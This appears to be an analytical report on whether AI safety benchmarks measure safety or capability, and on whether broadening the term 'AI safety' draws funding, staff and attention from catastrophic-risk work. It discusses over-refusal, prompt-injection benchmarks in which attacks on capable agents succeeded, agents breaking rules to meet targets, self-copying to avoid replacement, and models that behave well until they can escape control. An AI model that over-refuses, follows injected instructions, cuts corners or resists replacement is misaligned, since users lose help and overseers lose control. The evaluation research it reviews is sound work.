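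The design of a test can affect a model's ranking more than the subject being tested. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark predicted its rank for racial bias on that benchmark much better than its rank for gender bias on a different one. The average correlations differed by 0.72. A gender bias score may therefore mostly reflect how a model handles a particular kind of question.

Desai and colleagues also found that a multiple-choice refusal test resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled refusal tests in which an AI judge reads a model's free-form answers. They conclude that the scoring format predicts agreement between tests better than the concept does. But every AI-judged test in that comparison was a refusal test, and only one refusal test lacked a judge. With so little overlap, the effects of format and subject are hard to separate, so the bias result is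 stronger evidence.

The questions also differ between benchmarks. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety datasets by meaning. One dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. The median prompt was under 140 characters in three datasets and over 700 in the other two.

Capability labels have a different weakness. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so the two labels hardly distinguish the tests. Capability tests may agree mainly because a generally able model does well on all of them, so their agreement doesn't prove that AI researchers define "reasoning" more carefully than "bias".

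### Safety tests that follow capabilities

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

Ignoring plus and minus signs, Desai and colleagues found that these tests' correlation with capability tests was, on average, only 0.04 higher than their correlation with tests of other safety concepts. This supports the narrower claim that some safety scores follow capabilities at least as closely as they follow other safety scores, but not the claim that safety benchmarks in general actually measure capabilities.

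Even a strong negative correlation can be hard to interpret. On WMDP, the weapons benchmark, wrong answers count as safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions in the sample, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and trains it to stop refusing.

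Refusal and over-refusal tests are the clearest exceptions to the pattern. A model could get a perfect refusal score by declining everything, so over-refusal tests check whether it also declines harmless requests that look dangerous. The two kinds of test measure different things, since models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Reporting both scores makes it much harder for a developer to present a merely unhelpful model as a safe one.

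Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for older and newer models and found the same patterns:

| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra agreement among capability tests with the same label, compared with safety tests | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Extra correlation of the four safety concepts with capabilities, compared with other safety concepts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
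| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

### The BBQ bias test

BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, is an example of how a capability score can be reported as a safety score. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong: John, Maria, or "not answerable". The passage gives no reason to pick either, so the right answer is "not answerable". A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly.

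This is BBQ's ambiguous setting. In the disambiguated setting, the passage contains the answer. It might add that Maria lifts twice as much as John, and the model has to read carefully and say "Maria". BBQ includes these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, partly because a model that always answered "not answerable" would otherwise get a perfect score.

In their preprint, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capabilities of 76.8% for disambiguated questions and −37.3% for ambiguous ones. More capable models are reliably better at finding an answer that is in the passage, but not at resisting a stereotype when the answer is missing.

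BBQ also has both an accuracy score, which is the share of right answers, and a bias score, which measures whether a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 ambiguous questions right. The first model's 20 mistakes all fit stereotypes, while 10 of the second model's mistakes fit them and 10 go against them. The models have the same accuracy, but only the first consistently leans towards stereotypes.

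Desai and colleagues tested whether accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to bias or to reasoning. They took the average size of its correlations with reasoning tests and subtracted the average size of its correlations with other bias tests, so a positive number means that BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning. This difference, which they call a relabelling statistic, was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The same calculation for an over-refusal test gave −0.52 or lower for every capability they tried, so the method does not reassign every test to capabilities.

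The 0.15 figure is less damning than it may sound, for two reasons. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both settings, so half of the average comes from questions that were always meant to test reading. Bias tests also agree so poorly with one another that almost any of them might look closer to something else. The result is a good reason not to treat BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias alone, but it does not show that the ambiguous questions fail to detect bias.

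Companies nevertheless report the accuracy figure. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting higher accuracy on disambiguated questions as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had made the purpose of those questions clear. Desai and colleagues list 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and show bias benchmarks for only three of them. BBQ accuracy was the only one for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

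A company that reports better reading comprehension as reduced bias overstates its progress on safety, even if it unthinkingly copied the practice from competitors. It could easily fix this by publishing both the bias score and the accuracy for each setting.

### Four tests of AI agents

An agent is an AI system that can act, for example by sending emails or running code. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Youting Wang and colleagues examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.

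R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527. Its score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690

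A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 does not directly count the safe records a model labels correctly. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the "always unsafe" program 0.5, the same as guessing.

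The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a set of exam questions, and balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels correctly, correlated at only 0.16, although it was based on the same answers from nearly the same models.

The benchmarks also disagreed about which models were safest. Each model in this table came first or last of 18 on at least one of them, counting ties:

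| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent resistance | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm score. But AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. The same model gave usable output in only 116 of 300 InjecAgent cases, and its resistance score of 0.32 covers only those cases. The score would be 0.12 if every unusable output counted as a successful attack, and 0.74 if they all counted as safe.

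### Why small panels mislead

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. The correlation had been −0.64 in their first seven models, which suggested a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also flag danger where there is none.

The early result could easily have arisen by chance. If two rankings of seven models are unrelated, their correlation will still be at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time. With 18 models, that happens about once in 30 times. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups reached 0.5.

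Eighteen models is also a small sample. Depending on which developer's models were left out, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, because models from the same company tend to be similar. The evidence for a trade-off disappears in the larger panel, but a trade-off could still exist.

The same caution applies to charges of safety-washing and to a company's evidence against them. In a test of only seven models, chance could produce a close correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities, or hide a real one.

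### Newer agents, the same disagreement

The disagreement is not confined to older models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and ran 12 more recent models on four of them. Three were AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The other, ODCV-Bench, tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. In this table a higher number is less safe:

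| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | — | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The actual rankings scored 0.10, so they agreed less than random rankings usually do. However, 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored zero on InjecAgent, so its ranking contained almost no information.

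AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench unsurprisingly give different results, since the first tests whether a model refuses to help a criminal and the second tests whether it resists pressure to cut corners. The two prompt-injection tests are harder to reconcile, because attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded in AgentDojo and never in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that these capable agents follow every instruction they find, but if so, the InjecAgent attacks should have worked too. They also note that results were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a setup fault affecting all of them would produce the same pattern. Someone should reproduce the scores of 1.00 before anyone relies on them.

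### A stretched label or many kinds of safety

Weak agreement between safety tests fits both the idea that people have stretched the word "safety" to cover unrelated things and the idea that safety has always had many parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. People accept the score as meaningful even though the five signs it adds up, including heart rate and muscle tone, need not rise and fall together.

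The comparison is limited because doctors agree on the five signs and how to add them up, while AI safety has no agreed list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. When the creators of two benchmarks choose their own definitions, their results could differ because of the models, the definitions or the measurements. ESG ratings have a similar problem, and most of their disagreement came from measuring the same category in different ways.

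Narrower labels seem to work better. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that uses jailbreaks to get models to answer forbidden questions. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and their results largely agree. The correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores, though the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Developers may therefore be able to compare compliance with harmful requests across tests, even though they can't do so for "safe" as a general label.

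None of these studies shows that the category has widened over time. Desai and colleagues grouped models by release date but did not group benchmarks that way. To detect widening, someone would have to compare older safety benchmarks with newer ones and see whether the newer ones agree less. The evidence so far shows only that a buyer who is told a model "scored well on safety" needs to ask which test was used.

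### From a score to actual harm

Even a test with a precise label may be a poor measure of how much harm a model causes. According to Yu and colleagues, 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often real users make that request.

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. The expected rates of harmful answers are:

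self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = about 1 in 100,000 queries

sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 = about 900 in 100,000 queries

The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but users would encounter one kind of failure about 800 times as often as the other. (The published table gives 120 in 100,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) This comparison still leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

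Many tests also describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent does. In one test, a babysitter can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal, and almost any model can pick the right option.

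Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two ways of finding out whether a model would copy itself to avoid being replaced. A questionnaire explains the situation in a few sentences and asks for a yes or no. A working agent would have to notice in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, that it was going to be replaced, and then decide what to do without being given a list of options. They count both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as questionnaires, although Ren and colleagues treat MACHIAVELLI as a test of behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that whether a model's answers predict its actions is an open question.

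### Whether developers report capabilities correlations

There is little sign that benchmark creators have adopted Ren and colleagues' recommendation to report how closely scores on each new safety benchmark correlate with capabilities. Li and colleagues were still proposing this in 2026, as one of eight items in a minimum reporting standard for agent-safety benchmarks. Of the 40 benchmarks they examined, 24 reported only safety, not how well the agents did their ordinary work.

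Desai and colleagues' list of model releases records which benchmarks companies used, but not whether any company published a correlation alongside its scores. A company with a single new model cannot calculate a correlation, which requires results from many models. Benchmark creators are better placed to do it, and it now takes less computation because Desai and colleagues released the results they had used about 1,050 hours of processor time to collect. The creator of a new test could run it on some of the same models and compare.

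Anyone who publishes a correlation should also report how many models and developers it covers, the scoring rule, and how much the correlation changes when one developer's models are left out.

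## Does catastrophic-risk work lose money, people or attention?

People who fear dilution say that work on catastrophic risk loses out when other work shares its name. This could mean that it receives a smaller share of a growing total, less than it did before, or less than it would have received if the label had stayed narrow. Only the last would show that the wider label did harm, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what donors and graduates would have done under a narrow label.

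### When newcomers cost committed projects money

Suppose a funder can't tell claimants apart and divides its money equally. Ten committed projects and two others share $12 million, so the committed ones receive $10 million. A few years later the same ten are among 40 claimants sharing $40 million. Their share has fallen from 83% to 25%, but they still receive $10 million. In general:

money for committed projects = total money × committed projects ÷ all claimants

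| Claimants | Total money | Share for the ten committed projects | Amount they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $12 million | 83% | $10 million |
| 40 | $40 million | 25% | $10 million |
| 40 | $60 million | 25% | $15 million |
| 40 | $24 million | 25% | $6 million |

If the number of committed projects stays the same, they lose money only if the number of claimants grows proportionally faster than total funding. In the last row, funding doubles while the number of claimants more than triples.

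The funder's accounts can't show whether the widening gained or lost money for these ten projects, which received the $15 million in the third row. If donors would have given them $20 million under a narrow label, the widening cost them $5 million even though their income rose. If donors would have given them only $10 million, it gained them $5 million.

Most funders read proposals, which helps the committed projects. If reviewers judge well enough to give each committed project three times as much as each of the others, the ten committed projects receive half of the $40 million, or $20 million. But a panel with 120 hours can spend ten hours on each of 12 proposals and only three on each of 40. If the shorter reviews are no better than chance, the committed projects fall back to $10 million. Newcomers can therefore do harm by using up reviewers' time, even when they bring enough money for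 everyone.

The funding records described earlier show no absolute loss of money. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round put about $4 million into work that fits the narrow sense of "AI safety", while Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical research in 2025. Two programmes don't establish a trend, but only large cuts elsewhere would cancel out a difference of that size. It is unclear whether this work's share of AI safety funding has fallen, because that depends on which other spending counts as AI safety.

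### How many people work on catastrophic risk

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed headcount and updates a 2022 estimate. It uses full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

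McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. Part of the increase may come from finding groups that the 2022 estimate missed.

The founding dates in the 2025 lists help to separate real growth from more thorough counting. Of the 1,093 people at active organisations, 438 worked at ones founded in 2023 or later, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the start-up Goodfire. The older organisations had 655 people, which is 255 more than the estimate for the whole field in 2022. They may have hired those people since, or the earlier count may have missed them. Even if every older organisation was already at its 2025 size in 2022, and three that have since closed are added to the 2022 total, the total still grew by about 60%.

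McAleese also estimated that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year. That figure is less reliable, because the calculation counts each organisation at its 2025 size from the year it opened. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

Most of the organisations on the lists work on catastrophic risk, but some have wider interests. The policy list includes the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member said that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks of transformative AI. Removing those three organisations and three-quarters of the Leverhulme staff would cut the policy total from 489 to about 390, still nearly four times the 2022 estimate.

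Other errors make the count too low. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten people, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and that some people work on safety full time at organisations that don't use the label. The researcher argued that McAleese had counted only the people at AI safety organisations. A count like that could rise when an existing group adopts the label, even if nobody there changes what they do.

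Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition, covering only technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. It leaves out policy and deliberate misuse. The review lists about 800 papers, posts and other links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. But the reviewers also searched more thoroughly, according to its *Methodology* page, which estimates the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, a list of 200 would have grown to only 288 in two years.

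The figures for 2026 are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That is alarming if the danger is as large as many of them think, but the field could still be growing. All the counts show more people working on catastrophic risk than a few years ago. We can't tell from these counts how many would be working on it if "AI safety" had kept its narrower meaning.

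### The drift towards easier problems

A growing headcount would be less reassuring if the new people avoided the most important problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that most of them do. It calls this habit "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small but visible results. He carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can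 easily measure whether his results make a catastrophe less likely.

A field can shift toward easy problems without anyone switching to them, if people working on hard problems leave at a higher rate. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 40% of the first group and 80% of the second find reasons and money to continue. After two years, 8 people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so the easy problems' share has risen from half to four-fifths.

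According to Wentworth, AI companies also select which safety theories to adopt. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI needs a safety strategy and consults two experts. One expert's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, but the other's could just about be read as allowing it, so the company adopts a version of the second theory. The executive may be cynical or may only be rationalising.

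Wentworth adds that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they see no way to start, and justify it later. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which bring in fairly typical science students. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

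The essay assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer on the forum objected that much of the supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because researchers should consider where they can make progress. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS training programme but right that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

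The dispute depends on how much the easier work helps. If solving a hard problem would reduce the risk ten times as much as solving an easy one, but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to solve it, the easy problem is the better choice. Wentworth thinks work like Bob's does nothing about the obstacles most likely to prove fatal, and if so, it doesn't matter how quickly Bob makes progress.

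There is some sign that agent foundations, a type of mathematical research, has lost people in absolute terms. McAleese's list shows 17 people at organisations in this category that existed in 2022 and 8 at those active in 2025. The fall comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which left the subject out of pessimism, not because newcomers had taken its money. The numbers are small and leave out many academics, and the reviewer who defended prioritisation thought this kind of research was growing.

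The drift that Wentworth describes could happen even in a field where everyone used "AI safety" in its narrow sense. Bob is trying to prevent catastrophes, and Alice still works on them after she gives up. A wider label would make the drift worse if it brought in funders who knew less about the subject and so relied more on visible results. Comparing what specialist and general funders renew could test this.

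Published lists are a poor way to measure the drift, because people may work on hard problems for years without producing anything to list. Arb Research acknowledges that it tried to include early, hard-to-describe work but mostly captured research that people can already write papers about.

### Safety researchers inside AI companies

AI companies can offer safety researchers high salaries and access to the most powerful models. Critics worry that people who would have worked independently on catastrophic risk join these companies instead, where commercial pressure shapes what they study and their presence makes the company look responsible. A defender would answer that someone has to do safety work where the dangerous systems are built, and that people inside can argue with colleagues, notice reckless behaviour and report it.

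The number of people involved depends on which jobs count. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together, these 90 people are 15% of all the technical safety researchers in the count. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", repeatedly adjusting a model until its outputs improve. Adding 500 company employees would raise the companies' share to more than half, if none of them were already in McAleese's count.

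Whether those 500 people are working on catastrophic risk depends on how one expects AI to develop. The case for iterative alignment, as Arb Research summarises it, is that language models don't seem very dangerous, they may develop smoothly into human-level AI, and methods that work now should keep working. Someone who accepts this can regard a team that makes a chatbot more obedient as helping to prevent disaster, while someone who expects advanced systems to deceive their developers will see the team's work as mostly product development.

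Arb Research estimates that, among five large companies, safety teams make up under 5% of staff at the company with the highest share and under 1% at the one with the lowest. A safety team with a small share of staff may still be growing, even if its share is falling. For example, if a company grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 and its safety researchers increase from 50 to 90, their share falls from 5% to 3%.

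When a researcher leaves a charity to do the same work at Anthropic, the charity loses someone but work on catastrophic risk does not. That work does lose someone if the researcher ends up making a product more pleasant to use and nobody fills the old job. People also move into catastrophic-risk work from other jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic reassigned more technical staff than the 90 people McAleese had counted at all four companies a year earlier, although some of the reassigned staff went to other tasks.

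The broad label explains only some of these moves. A graduate might have offers from a charity that studies how to control advanced systems and a company whose "safety team" filters spam. The label affects the choice if the graduate picks the company because both jobs seem to be about preventing catastrophes, but not if they understand the difference and prefer the salary. Headcounts cannot distinguish these cases, but interviews with people who recently changed jobs might.

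### What a broad label can bring

A wider field also has more people who might later turn to catastrophic risk. A security engineer who protects shopping assistants from prompt injection learns how to handle systems that read hostile instructions, which also helps in guarding a system that runs a laboratory. Suppose the broad label attracts 1,000 people and 5% of them later move to catastrophic-risk work. That adds 50 people, a large increase for a field of about 1,100. If the label also leads 80 people who would have worked on catastrophic risk to take everyday safety jobs by mistake, the field has a net loss of 30. The 1,000, 5% and 80 are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures.

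Some applied work also reduces catastrophic risk, without anyone changing jobs. A company may pay for a jailbreak-resistant filter to block rude jokes, and the same filter may block instructions for making a nerve agent. Applied work helps most when the everyday failure and the catastrophic one have the same cause. It helps less with a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to escape control, because customers would have no problems to report.

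Broad coalitions can also win political support that a small group worried about extinction could not. But the allies then help decide what the coalition asks for, as Drexler found when nanotechnology became a national programme. People focused on catastrophic risk gain if the coalition still pursues their most important requests, and may lose if it settles for rules on privacy and labelling.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

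If new money for AI safety draws in established scientists, they could either change what they study or describe their existing work differently. The best evidence on how readily scientists change topics comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside money for a topic it has chosen and invites scientists to apply.

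Myers compared the wording of each invitation with the scientists' earlier publications, using a program that gives the most weight to rare terms shared by two documents. Myers then estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on that similarity, the money on offer and the likely number of competitors.

A topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change in direction "qualitatively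 small".

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A 20% chance of $1 million is worth $200,000, and a 40% chance of $2 million is worth $800,000, four times as much.

One standard deviation is a modest change of topic. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same kind of monkey would be unusually similar to that work, while testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as similar as an average next project. It takes the fourfold increase to get the scientist to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one.

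If AI researchers responded like these medical scientists, a foundation that doubled its AI safety grants would not move most of them even one standard deviation. The increase would be enough to attract people who already worked on related topics, and more than enough to get researchers to put a new title and introduction on existing work. A sudden rise in safety proposals after new funding is therefore likely to come mostly from these two sources. ACSH, a US science advocacy group, adds in its summary of the working paper that many scientists who changed direction returned to their earlier interests when the grant ended.

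The same reluctance protects work on catastrophic risk. A researcher who has spent ten years on loss of control is unlikely to switch to studying biased hiring software for a slightly larger grant. People at the start of their careers, as Alice and Bob were, have less invested in a subject, so money and labels could influence them more.

AI researchers may find it easier to change subject than medical scientists do, though. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Someone who studies bias in a language model can often study deception in the same model on the same computers. NIH staff also said they used these invitations to fill neglected areas, which scientists may have liked less to begin with, so it might take less money to draw researchers to a fashionable subject.

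If someone repeated the study with AI safety grants, a researcher who described old work in new words would appear to have changed subject, because the program measures similarity by vocabulary. Detecting such relabelling would require comparing the experiments people ran before and after the grant. Redirected research can still be worth its price. Myers found that more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

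### Whether worries about AI compete for attention

Some people openly treat AI risks as competing for attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The fear of dilution is the opposite worry, that talk of everyday harms under the name "AI safety" might leave less concern for catastrophes.

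In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim with three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

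Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how large the impact would be. If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
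|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would look significant by chance. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than noise. The decrease narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

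The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. They still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This makes it less plausible that concern about everyday harms pushes out concern about catastrophes, but doesn't rule it out. People began with strong worries about immediate harms and weaker ones about extinction, and a weak worry may be easier to displace. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate harms. Their article reports only the effects of the headlines about existential risks, but they have published the data, so someone could check whether the headlines about immediate harms reduced concern about existential risks.

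Even that would not test the effect of the label "AI safety", because the headlines stated clearly which danger they were about. Someone misled by safety-washing might hear that a company has a large "AI safety" programme, not realise that it consists of content filters, and conclude that experts are dealing adequately with the problem of controlling advanced AI. Researchers could test this by describing the same programme to two groups, calling it "AI safety" for one and "content filtering" for the other, and then asking how worried they were about losing control of AI.

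*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That is reasonable for public opinion, since a person can worry about two things at once. It is less convincing for a minister with an hour a week for AI, or a summit with four sessions. The evidence on official agendas is mixed, since the international summits broadened theirs after Bletchley while Britain's institute narrowed its own.

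### The missing comparison

To find out whether widening the definition of "AI safety" reduces funding for catastrophic-risk work, researchers would have to compare similar funders, only some of which widened theirs. Suppose two foundations each gave $10 million a year to catastrophic-risk work in 2022. One kept a narrow call for proposals and was giving that work $18 million a year by 2026. The other opened its call to any harm from AI and was giving it $14 million. Both gave more than before, but the $4 million gap would suggest that widening the call slowed the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's governance programme, which still makes catastrophic risk a condition of funding, could serve as one of the narrow funders.

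A job board could run a similar test of whether the broad label draws applicants away from catastrophic-risk work. It could randomly show some visitors a single "AI safety" category and others separate categories for catastrophic risk and everyday harms, then compare which jobs they applied for. If visitors who saw the single category were less likely to apply for catastrophic-risk jobs, the difference would be due to the label, because visitors were assigned at random.

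The comparison between foundations is harder to interpret because foundations choose when to widen their calls. A foundation might widen its call because it had run out of good proposals on catastrophic risk. Its spending on them would then have levelled off anyway, and the label would not have caused the $4 million gap. The foundation's rejected applications could help to show which explanation is right. If it turned down strong proposals on catastrophic risk after widening the call, while funding weaker ones on other harms, the strong proposals did lose money to the weaker ones.
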